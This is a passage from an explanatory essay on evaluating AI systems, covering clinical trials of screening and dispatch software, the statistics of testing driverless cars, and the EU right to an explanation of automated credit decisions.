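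Larger bodies of evidence are less favourable to AI. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled 13 prospective and retrospective studies with 1.03 million screens. The detection rate with AI was 1.01 times the rate with double reading (0.96 to 1.07), so on average AI found no more cancers. Two earlier prospective studies, in Sweden and Hungary, found increases in detection of only 4 to 5 per cent. Hernström and colleagues suggest that MASAI's larger gain could be due to different software or to radiologists seeing the scores and circles while they read.

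Google's mammography system shows why a new site still needs its own checks. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that the system detected 54.1 per cent of cancers in 115,973 past mammograms from the British health service, compared with 43.7 per cent for the first human reader. Researchers then ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect care. The data there differed enough from the past mammograms that the system's threshold needed recalibrating, as with the sepsis model at different hospitals.

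A programme with similar machines and radiologists therefore has good reason to expect MASAI's procedure to reduce radiologists' workload safely. It has less reason to expect the procedure to find 29 per cent more cancers, and a programme that buys another product can't assume either result. ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half* reports that randomised trials are under way in Norway, Australia and the United Kingdom, and these may provide more direct evidence. MASAI's results also don't cover other uses of AI in screening. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes a separate randomised trial in Stockholm, in which AI selects women for an additional MRI scan.

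### The system that listened to emergency calls

When someone's heart stops outside hospital, the dispatcher who takes the emergency call has to recognise the cardiac arrest quickly and tell the caller how to give chest compressions. Stig Nikolaj Blomberg and colleagues in Copenhagen tested software that transcribes emergency calls as they happen, updates its estimate of the probability of cardiac arrest every second, and gives alerts without reasons.

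The team first tested the software on recorded calls. Their 2019 study in *Resuscitation* covered 108,607 calls, of which 918 concerned a cardiac arrest. The software recognised 84.1 per cent of the arrests and the dispatchers 72.5 per cent. Its median time to recognition was 44 seconds, compared with 54 for the dispatchers. Its specificity was slightly lower, at 97.3 per cent compared with 98.8.

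The randomised trial ran from September 2018 to December 2019. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) report it in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*. Whenever the software suspected an arrest, a random assignment determined whether the dispatcher saw the alert. The main analysis covered the 654 eligible calls in which a national registry later confirmed an arrest:

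| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher began instructions for chest compressions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

The difference in recognition was not significant (p = 0.15). Seeing an alert also hardly changed how quickly dispatchers recognised the arrest. They took an average of 20 seconds after an alert appeared, and 22 seconds after a hidden alert would have appeared.

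The software performed as well on live calls as the earlier test on recordings had suggested. Over the 169,049 calls it processed during the trial, its sensitivity was 85.0 per cent, compared with 77.5 per cent for the dispatchers. But the earlier test covered only the software, so it couldn't show how dispatchers would respond to an alert.

However, the trial doesn't prove that the alerts were useless. The team had planned for a difference of 10 percentage points, but dispatchers who saw no alert already recognised 90.5 per cent of the arrests the software detected, so recognition could have risen by only 9.5 points even if every dispatcher had obeyed every alert. The observed difference was 2.6 points, with a rough 95 per cent confidence interval from −2 to 7. The trial also had no non-inferiority margin or similar limit for deciding when a difference was too small to matter, so its non-significant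 result is weak evidence that the two groups were the same.

### Why the alerts changed so little

Hildt points out that no study has investigated why the dispatchers seemed to disregard the alerts. She thinks the lack of explanation may have mattered, because the dispatchers had no way to tell whether an alert was right. She cites a detailed analysis by Julia Amann and colleagues, who suggest that adding explanations could increase trust and compliance.

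An explanation might have helped if it gave the dispatcher something to check. For example, the screen could have highlighted a caller's remark that the patient was making a strange snoring noise, which can be a sign of cardiac arrest. The dispatcher could then have asked at once whether the patient was breathing normally. But she would have had to read the screen while talking to a frightened caller. Following more of the alerts would also have done harm in many calls, because most alerts were false.

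In the group that saw alerts, 2,122 of the 2,581 alerts (82 per cent) were false, so a dispatcher who ignored one was usually right. Blomberg and colleagues calculate that if dispatchers had obeyed every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances on emergency runs. That is about 28 extra runs for each additional arrest, but only 2.7 per cent more runs in total. A city with spare ambulances might well accept this, though most of the alerts each dispatcher saw would have been false.

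Too little training is another possible cause. Dispatchers who accepted an alert were supposed to send an ambulance and a physician, but Blomberg and colleagues concluded afterwards that the dispatchers should have received more education. The same dispatchers handled both groups of calls. If they learned from the alerts what to listen for, they may also have improved when no alert appeared, which would have hidden some of the alerts' benefit.

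The comparison with MASAI suggests that a system can be useful even if it gives no reasons and often raises false alarms. The Swedish radiologists received no reasons either, and in the first report screening detected no cancer in 93 per cent of the women with a score of 10. But a radiologist can look again at a circled area and, if it seems harmless, dismiss it within seconds. The Danish dispatcher could not see the patient and had to decide whether to send an ambulance. MASAI also changed how the work was done by assigning a second reader to high-risk images, while the Danish alert only added a message to the dispatcher's screen.

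To separate the causes, researchers could randomly show some dispatchers the words behind an alert and give some of them practice on old calls. They could also raise the software's threshold for part of the trial, so that fewer alerts were false. Without such a trial, the Copenhagen result gives no evidence on whether explanations would have helped.

### How much evidence regulators require

Few medical AI products have had a trial like either of these. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, both studied in randomised trials. In *Nature Medicine* in 2024, Sammy Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues examined 521 FDA-authorised AI devices. They found randomised trials for 22, about 4 per cent, and no published clinical validation for 226. If software only measures the volume of an organ on a scan, a comparison with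 careful manual measurements may be enough without a randomised trial. But such a comparison can't show whether an alert will change what a clinician does.

In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance on what developers of AI devices should submit. It recommends that they describe the model and its data, test the model on data independent of the development data, and report its performance for relevant subgroups of patients. It also recommends telling users about the device's intended use, performance and known limitations, for instance in a short summary called a model card, and encourages plans for monitoring after release. The draft is close to the validation view in that its transparency recommendations mainly concern information about the device, most of which a developer could provide without explaining individual outputs.

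American law gives explanation a larger role in deciding which software the FDA reviews. Under a 2016 statute, some software that makes recommendations to doctors doesn't count as a medical device if it lets them independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify for this exemption. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its interpretation of other parts of the exemption but kept the independent-review condition.

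For exempt software, the doctor's ability to review the reasons replaces the regulator's review of the evidence. The experiments with clinicians suggest that this is a weak safeguard, since people who receive an explanation often follow faulty advice anyway. It is even weaker in an emergency. The FDA recognised in its 2022 guidance that a clinician making a time-critical decision may not have time to review the basis of a recommendation, and a dispatcher who receives a cardiac-arrest alert has only seconds.

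## Driverless cars and the amount of testing that rare failures demand

The Swedish screening trial could compare hundreds of cancers because radiologists found cancer in about one in every 180 women. Road deaths are much rarer. In 2013 Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles and 32,719 people died in crashes, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A developer who relies on test-driving alone will therefore need a very large number of miles to show that a driverless car is no more dangerous than a human driver.

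### How many miles without a death

Assume that a car has the same small probability p of a fatal failure in every mile, and that a failure in one mile makes a failure in another neither more nor less likely. The chance of driving n miles without one is then

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the death rate is below p, testers need a clean run so long that a car with a rate of p would have only a 5 per cent chance of achieving it. Setting e^(−pn) equal to 0.05 gives

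n = −ln(0.05)/p ≈ 3/p

The American traffic death rate is 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

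One death during the test makes it much longer. The chance of at most one death in n miles is e^(−pn)(1 + pn), which falls to 5 per cent when pn reaches about 4.7. The test must then cover 4.7/p miles, or about 435 million. With two deaths, it must cover about 578 million.

Driving these distances can only show that the car is no worse than the benchmark. Measuring a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20 per cent would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. If the car were 20 per cent safer than human drivers, testers would need 11 billion miles for an 80 per cent chance of showing that it was safer at all. A bigger improvement would take fewer miles to show. A car with a fifth of the human death rate would have about an 87 per cent chance of passing a test of 578 million miles that allowed two deaths.

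Injuries are common enough to test for. With 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, Kalra and Paddock's formula requires only 3.9 million miles without an injury. They also point out that the human benchmark changes and has fallen since 1994, when it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a rate of 1.34 for 2022, which would reduce the required distance without a death from 275 million miles to about 224 million.

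### Software that must almost never fail

Aircraft engineers faced this problem earlier, with stricter targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered control programs that may fail no more than about once in a billion hours. Under the 3/p rule, showing this by testing requires 3 billion hours without a failure, which is some 340,000 years on one machine or 340 years on a thousand. They concluded that such testing is infeasible, as did Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini in the same year. At 25 miles an hour, the American road-death rate is about one death in 3.7 million hours, so the target for cars is some 270 times less strict, and a large fleet can drive enough hours to test for it.

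Butler and Finelli examined two ways of avoiding so much testing. One is to fix each bug engineers find, plot how the failure rate falls, and extrapolate. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs to less than 0.1 per cent as programmers removed six bugs. But if the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last one would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take hundreds of thousands of years.

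Engineers can also have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the output that at least two versions agree on. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested independence by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. For very reliable programs, testing independence would itself take too long, because the testers would have to wait for failures to coincide.

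### What knowledge of the design can add

The probability that a car is safe after a clean run depends on how likely it was to be safe before the test, so 95 per cent confidence does not mean a 95 per cent probability that the car is safe. Suppose a hundred companies each submit a car and only one design is good enough. If the other 99 have death rates just above the limit, about five of them will pass by luck, and about five of the six cars that pass will be too dangerous.

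Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, show how to include such prior knowledge cautiously. An assessor states a demanding goal ε for the death rate, such as a hundredth of the human rate, and her confidence θ, before any road testing, that the car meets it. Many sets of beliefs fit those two numbers, and the method uses whichever gives the least favourable result. After n miles without a death, the probability that the car's rate is no higher than p is at least

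θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)]

With p at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, an assessor who starts 50 per cent confident needs about 273 million miles to reach 95 per cent, almost the same as Kalra and Paddock's figure. One who starts 90 per cent confident needs only 69 million.

Zhao and colleagues suggest a limit of one death in 10¹⁵ miles for the best possible car. With that limit, a single death would raise her requirement to about 1.6 billion miles. The method has to allow for the possibility that a car meeting the goal would be nearly perfect. Such a car would almost never kill anyone, so a death would be strong evidence that the car is bad.

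Zhao and colleagues suggest that an assessor could base the 90 per cent confidence on the record of similar systems, simulated driving, and checks on simple safety components, such as a monitor that stops the car without using machine learning. Engineers can check a component like that by conventional methods. Such checks provide a form of understanding, because the assessor's confidence comes from knowing why the design should prevent deaths. She doesn't need to be able to explain why a neural network braked on a particular occasion.

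London's warning about plausible theories also applies here. If the assessor's grounds actually justified only 50 per cent confidence, she would stop testing about 200 million miles too early.

### Waymo's record in 2026

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human at the wheel in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta by the end of June 2026. Waymo's *Safety Impact* page compares the number of crashes its cars had, regardless of fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages on that page. The intervals are exact Poisson intervals for those counts and ignore any uncertainty in the human figure.

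| Crashes involving | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79 to 85% |

The human figures come from police reports of crashes involving passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also counts each vehicle in a crash, rather than each crash, because a collision between two human drivers is an accident for both. Comparing Waymo's vehicles with a count of human crashes would make its cars look nearly twice as dangerous as they are.

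Some choices in the comparison with human drivers favour Waymo, but not by enough to explain its lower crash rates. The company raises the human injury figure to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that drivers never report to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 per cent. Waymo's cars sometimes travel empty, which leaves fewer people to hurt, but airbags go off in empty cars too, and the reduction in airbag crashes is just as large. The comparison does not adjust for the time of day.

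The size of the reduction also depends on the city, mainly because human crash rates differ. Waymo had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human rates were 6.71 and 2.49. The reduction was therefore 90 per cent in San Francisco and 65 per cent in Los Angeles.

Waymo sorts crashes into eleven types. Its cars had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had, and 7 with pedestrians instead of 93. The reduction was much smaller for front-to-rear collisions, with 88 instead of 169, and these made up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. Waymo's cars had 9 head-on crashes in which an airbag went off, and human drivers would have had 13, but the difference was not statistically significant.

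The precision of a comparison between Waymo's cars and human drivers depends mainly on how many crashes Waymo's cars have had and how large the difference is, just as a poll's precision depends on how many people answer it and hardly at all on the size of the country. Critics object that Waymo has driven less than a hundredth of one per cent of the distance Americans drive in a year, but that matters little for the statistics.

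A better objection is that Waymo's own researchers wrote the main analyses. They published earlier versions, covering 7.1 million and 56.7 million miles, in a peer-reviewed journal, *Traffic Injury Prevention*. The insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a study of liability claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the study found 88 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than for human drivers generally. The reductions were almost as large compared with drivers of recent cars with modern safety equipment.

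*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for driverless cars with that for human drivers, using the crash reports that American regulators require from every operator of driverless cars. Its results agree with the large reductions that Waymo reported at intersections and in single-vehicle crashes, but they don't confirm Waymo's rates, because a mix of crash types can't show how often crashes happen. Outsiders can repeat Waymo's calculations from its published data, but they have to rely on Waymo for the mileage.

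The evidence on injuries is nonetheless strong enough to justify the claim that Waymo's cars have been in far fewer injury crashes than the average driver on the same city streets. That average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a careful, sober driver would be a higher standard.

### Why the record does not yet settle the question of deaths

Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. Even with no deaths, its 271 million miles would fall just short of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock require. A single death, even one that another driver caused, would raise the requirement to 435 million.

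Of the three crashes in the category of serious injury or death, anywhere from none to all three may have been fatal. At the national rates for 2013 and 2022, human drivers would cause about three or four deaths over the same distance. The record is therefore compatible with a death rate far below that of human drivers or about the same. The comparison is also rough because the national rates include freeways and motorcycles.

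Inferring fewer deaths from fewer injuries requires some knowledge of how crashes kill people. Bishop's reply to the RAND report, *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?* (2016), proposed counting crashes instead of deaths. Seat belts and airbags keep most crashes from being fatal, and they will still do so when a computer is driving. If the proportion of crashes that are fatal stays the same, fewer crashes will mean fewer deaths.

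That is a reasonable inference for the kinds of crash that people have, but a weaker one for new kinds. A driverless car might cause very few ordinary collisions but occasionally fail to recognise a person lying in the road and drive on at full speed. Waymo's large reductions in serious injuries and pedestrian crashes make it unlikely that such failures are common, but they could still happen often enough to affect a death rate of about one per 100 million miles.

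### When the roads or the software change

The 3/p rule assumes that every mile carries the same risk. Waymo's miles come from cities with little snow, and its comparison leaves out freeways. A car might have one serious crash per 100 million miles on clear roads and 30 on snow. Any amount of testing on clear roads in Phoenix would measure only the first rate. In a city where a tenth of the driving is on snow, the car would have 3.9 serious crashes per 100 million miles.

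The formula also assumes that failures are independent. Human drivers make their mistakes separately, but every car in a fleet may run the same software, so a fault triggered by a flood or a power cut could make hundreds of cars fail on the same afternoon. Ten million miles without a failure before that day would be much weaker evidence of safety than the formula implies, because they would all have tested the fleet in the same ordinary conditions.

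The software also changes. Waymo's total combines the miles from every release that has operated without a human driver, and the company explains that dividing them by release would leave too few for good statistics. But an update that fixes one fault can introduce another, so the combined record may not show how safe the current release is.

Comparing successive reports gives some evidence about recent releases. By the end of March 2026, Waymo had driven 220.6 million miles with about three serious-injury crashes, where human drivers would have had 50. Over the next three months it drove another 51 million miles, in which human drivers would have had about eight more, but its count stayed at about three. This suggests that that spring's releases were also safer than human drivers. The latest count may rise, however, because Waymo classifies a crash as serious only once it has the police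 report.

The death rate of each software release is much harder to test. At 51 million miles a quarter, Waymo would have to drive for about 16 months without a software change or a death to reach 275 million miles. A company that finds a fault in the second month should repair it, even though this means starting the count again.

Zhao and colleagues extend their method to updates by letting the assessor state what she knows about how the new failure rate compares with the old one. If she were 90 per cent confident that a new release is no more dangerous than the last, for example, she could carry over part of the old evidence. To justify that confidence, she would need to know what the engineers changed and how they tested it.

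A falling rate of human interventions does not show that a driverless car is safe, because a new software release can need fewer interventions in ordinary traffic and still contain a new fault that is rare and deadly. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, modelled how often human safety drivers took over from Waymo's software during 51 months of testing. They later argued that such trends can help a company plan but can't support a claim of safety.

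### What simulation and scenario tests can add

Developers can run a new release through millions of simulated miles before it carries a passenger. They can also repeat dangerous situations that a car might meet once in a decade, such as a child running out from behind a van.

*TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator that generates realistic traffic, rather than a fixed list of situations, to estimate a crash rate. In about 6,000 runs, the open-source driving system Autoware Universe crashed roughly four times per thousand miles, some 2,000 times the rate of an average human driver. A result that bad is useful even if the simulation is only roughly accurate. But the simulator gave the software the exact position of every other vehicle, so the test could not have revealed a camera's failure to detect one.

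A good result in simulation is harder to interpret. If a car drives a billion simulated miles without a death, the 3/p rule implies a low death rate in the simulated world. That rate applies to real streets only if the simulator reproduces everything there that could kill someone, but its designers can include only the dangers they know about.

Tests based on past crashes have a similar limit. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver in turn with their software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software avoids many fatal human mistakes. But the test can't reveal mistakes that only a computer would make, because no human driver made them.

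### Crash investigations and safety cases

In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. Engineers who examined the car's records found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and had moved the car to the kerb, as it would after a minor accident.

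In the statistics, this was one more injury crash, but the explanation showed that other cars with the same software could do the same thing, and Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles. The investigators needed to know what the software had concluded about the collision and what it did as a result, not every calculation in the neural networks, and they could check both against the recorded data. Such an explanation is easier to verify than a saliency map, because engineers can replay the event with the classification corrected and see whether the car stays where it is.

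Developers use a safety case before release, whereas an investigation comes after someone has been hurt. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. British regulators have long required safety cases for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. The writers of a safety case start with a general claim, divide it into narrower ones, give evidence for each, and explain why they believe the evidence is sufficient.

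One narrower claim about a driverless taxi might be that it won't hit pedestrians at night. To support this, the developer has to show that the sensors detect people in the dark, that the car can stop in time, and that it stops safely if a sensor fails. Track tests, simulations and road miles can provide evidence for each point. The developer must also explain why those tests are representative, for instance by showing that they included dark clothing, heavy rain and people lying down.

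Waymo relies on such a safety case, rather than its crash statistics, to claim that a release is safe enough to drive without a human. It checks each new release against criteria set in advance, and later uses the road record to check whether that process works. This seems the right use of both kinds of evidence, since a new release has no road record of its own and the reasons in a safety case may be wrong.

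The hardest part of a safety case to justify is the list of hazards. A case for Cruise's taxis could have included excellent tests of braking for pedestrians and still not considered what the car should do with a person underneath it. Road tests are unlikely to expose such an omission until someone is hurt, but an outside engineer may notice it if the developer lets her read the whole case, including its reasons for dismissing some hazards. Developers of language models have begun to write safety cases too, although they have much less experience of how their systems fail.

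## Credit decisions and the legal right to an explanation

Crash statistics help a regulator decide whether to allow a fleet of driverless cars on the roads, but someone turned down by a scoring system needs to know about her own case. European law now gives her a right to an explanation of it. The leading judgment concerns a mobile phone contract in Austria that would have cost €10 a month.

### The Austrian phone contract

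The operator refused the customer, known in the case as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her not creditworthy. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The agency objected that this would require it to reveal a trade secret, but a federal court ruled against it in 2019. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce that ruling, then decided that the agency had already complied, although it had told her nothing more.

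The information the agency had given her was of little use. It had sent her a score and stated that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. The score indicated very good credit standing, which made the refusal harder to understand.

CK sued again, and the Vienna court asked an expert what the agency had to disclose to her. The expert said this included, among other things, the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different people received the same value. The agency would also have to provide a list of scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

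The Vienna court then asked the EU's Court of Justice how to interpret the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. Article 22 lets them contest the decision, express their point of view and ask for a human to intervene. The word "explanation" appears only in a recital, part of the regulation's non-binding introduction. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had therefore argued that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation, and that companies could satisfy Article 15 with a general overview of how their systems worked.

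The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). It reasoned that the main purpose of the information is to let people contest a decision, which they can't do effectively without understanding the reasons for it. Article 15 therefore gives them "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of its result.

### What the company must explain, and to whom

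The company must give the customer a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. Sending her a formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, and the system's complexity doesn't excuse the company from explaining. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used and, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how it used them. For a credit profile, the judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much different data would have changed the result. Dun & Bradstreet must also explain how it arrived at a bad rating when the score it sent her was good.

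The words "actually applied" could matter a great deal, because a company that chooses between LIME and Shapley values based on which gives the more convenient reason may not be describing what its model did.

CK could have used the expert's list to check the agency's arithmetic, but few customers could have followed it. A short explanation is easier to follow, but she has to trust that it is accurate. The judges' ruling on trade secrets partly addressed this problem. A company that wants to protect a trade secret, or other people's personal data, must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the customer may see. The ruling also meant that Austria could not keep a rule that normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. An authority that has the formula could ask an expert to recalculate the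 score, although the judgment does not require this.

The right covers only decisions that rest solely on automated processing. In December 2023, in a case about the German agency SCHUFA, the court had already ruled that a credit score can itself be such a decision. The law firm Michalsons explains that the score counted as a decision because the lender relies on it. A credit agency therefore can't avoid the right just by saying that the phone company makes the decision. But if a loan officer really weighs the score against other evidence, the applicant may have no such right under the GDPR.

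In March 2026 the court limited access requests in another way. It ruled that a company may refuse a request made solely to obtain compensation for an alleged breach, according to Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice clarifies concept of 'abusive' request for access*. The ruling should not affect someone who wants to understand and contest a credit refusal.

### Why an accuracy figure does not answer the customer

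Suppose the agency could prove that its model is correct for 95 per cent of applicants. Of 10,000 people who apply, 1,000 would fail to pay. Using the model, the phone company refuses 1,100 people, 300 of whom would have paid. It accepts the other 8,900, of whom 200 fail to pay. The model is correct for 9,500 of the 10,000 applicants, but wrong for about 27 per cent of those refused. CK still couldn't tell from this figure whether she is one of the 300 who would have paid.

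The company can't easily measure those 300 mistakes either, because people it refuses never get the chance to pay. As with the pneumonia patients, past decisions determine which outcomes appear in the records. A lender could accept some applicants at random to find out, but it would lose money on those who didn't pay. Tests of credit models therefore tend to be weakest for the applicants who are refused, who have the most reason to complain.

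CK may also know things that the agency doesn't, for instance that it has confused her with someone else or used an old address. An explanation could show her that the mistake affected the decision and give her grounds to have it corrected. If the data are right, she might use the explanation to argue that the company drew an unreasonable conclusion from them, or to find out what to change before she applies again.

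The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends a right to explanation on similar grounds in "The Right to Explanation" (2022), arguing that people need explanations to look after their own interests within an institution. The argument from procedural fairness can be put this way:

1. An institution that makes a decision with serious effects on someone should give her a fair chance to answer the case against her.
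2. She can't answer a case she doesn't know.
3. The model's success with other applicants doesn't tell her what the case against her is.
4. Therefore the institution owes her its reasons, however accurate the model is.

This argument is about what the company owes CK and doesn't depend on whether anyone should trust the model. A lender might justifiably rely on a well-tested model and still owe reasons to the people it refuses. It could also give every applicant a perfect explanation of a bad model.

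One reply is that human decision-makers are no better at explaining their decisions. A bank manager may tell an applicant that her income is too low when he really rejected her because he disliked her accent, perhaps without realising it. John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that demanding more transparency from algorithms than from humans is a double standard.

The reply is right about human reasons, and it should make lawmakers less confident that a human reviewer will correct bad decisions. But a reason can help an applicant even if it wasn't the manager's real motive. If he blames her income and she shows him a payslip that proves he misread it, he has to change his decision or give another reason, which she can also challenge. He may keep inventing reasons. With a model, someone can correct the income and run it again. If the model still recommends refusal, the stated reason was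 at best incomplete. The double-standard argument therefore counts against demanding a complete account of the model's calculations, but not against demanding a reason that someone can check in this way.

### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter and colleagues denied that the GDPR required explanations, but they wanted companies to give them. They proposed counterfactual explanations, which tell applicants what would have changed the decision while revealing little about the model. In their example, a lender tells an applicant with an income of £30,000 that he would have received the loan if his income had been £45,000.

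To find such an explanation, software looks for the smallest change to the applicant's data that would produce the desired output. If x is her data, f is the model and y′ is the desired output, it searches for altered data x′ that minimise

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is large when the altered data don't give the desired output. The second, d, measures how far they are from her real data. The software increases λ, the weight on the first term, until the output is close enough to y′. Wachter and colleagues suggest measuring distance by

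d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, the typical distance of applicants from the median. Dividing by it puts pounds of income and years of employment on a comparable scale. This measure also tends to change only a few features, which keeps the explanation short.

Suppose a lender takes an applicant's income in thousands of pounds, subtracts three times her debts in thousands, and subtracts another 9 if her record shows a missed payment. It lends to anyone who scores at least 15. An applicant who earns £30,000, owes £5,000 and has a missed payment on her record scores 30 − 15 − 9 = 6. The lender could truthfully give her either of these explanations:

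- If your income had been £39,000, you would have received the loan.
- If your debts had been £2,000, you would have received the loan.

If the median absolute deviation is £12,000 for income and £2,000 for debts, the distances are 0.75 and 1.5, so the software would choose the explanation about income. Most people would find it easier to pay off £3,000 than to earn £9,000 more, but she can't learn from the income explanation that her debts matter, or from the debt explanation that a higher income would help.

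Neither explanation includes the missed payment. If the lender recorded it by mistake, correcting the record would raise her score to 15 and she would get the loan at once. The formula would not find this solution without an adjustment, because when most applicants have no missed payment, the median absolute deviation of that entry is zero and the formula would divide by zero. Someone at the lender has to decide how "far" a corrected record is from the existing one, and this choice may determine whether the applicant is told about the entry.

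Wachter and colleagues recognise that one counterfactual can be too narrow, so they recommend offering several and considering what the person can change. Their counterfactuals also hold all other features constant, but an applicant who moves to a better-paid job may have spent less time with her current employer, which a lender could count against her. The lender may also have replaced the model by the time she has paid off her debts.

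According to CDBF, a Swiss banking-law centre, explaining how changes in the data would affect the result is a good way to meet the court's requirements. Such counterfactuals might not be enough on their own, though, because the applicant must also be able to understand which data the company used. If she received a list of those data with the two explanations, she might notice the missed payment.

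The choice of distance measure can also produce nonsensical counterfactuals. When Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades, a simple distance measure produced a counterfactual that gave one student an earlier grade average of −1.6. Using the median absolute deviation instead produced sensible changes to the entrance-test score.

### Finding out whether a group is refused more often

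The law-school experiment also revealed a racial bias. For both black students in the examples, the nearest counterfactual that gave an average predicted grade included changing their race to white, which shows that their predictions depended on race. But Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the features that affect the output. They expect large-scale statistical analysis to be better at finding systematic bias than explanations of individual decisions.

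Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply to a lender, which refuses 200 people in group A and 400 in group B. The lender applies the same rules to everybody and sends each person it refuses a letter giving a true reason, such as high debts or less than two years at the same address. An applicant cannot tell from her own letter that people in group B are twice as likely to be refused, because finding that out requires counting the decisions for both groups.

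Counting the reasons for refusal as well can help to find the cause of the gap. Suppose the address rule was the only reason for refusing 30 people in group A and 150 in group B. Without the rule, the lender would refuse 170 people in group A and 250 in group B, and the gap would fall from 20 percentage points to 8. Individual explanations are useful here only if they are accurate and someone has collected them across many cases.

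A gap in refusal rates doesn't prove unfair treatment. The lender would still have to find out whether people who have moved recently are less likely to repay, and whether another rule would predict repayment as well with a smaller gap. The lender also needs to know each applicant's group, which lenders often don't record. Removing race or sex from the model isn't enough, because other features can carry much of the same information. Wachter and colleagues cite a study in which models that mainly used features people considered fair were less accurate and slightly more racially biased.

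### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk and requires both explanation and testing. Article 13 requires developers to make such a system transparent enough for the lender to interpret its output, and to supply instructions that cover its accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life. These provisions mainly help the lender and the regulator, but Article 86 lets the person affected ask the lender for a clear explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements.

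Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so it could help an applicant whose loan officer considered the score along with other evidence. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

Lenders were due to meet these obligations from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in The National Law Review, reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some systems, including credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for others. It is less clear whether the delay applies to Article 86, because that article is in a different chapter of the Act from Articles 13 and 15 but depends on the same definition of a high-risk system. Until the new duties begin, the GDPR is the safer basis for a claim like CK's.

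### What American law requires

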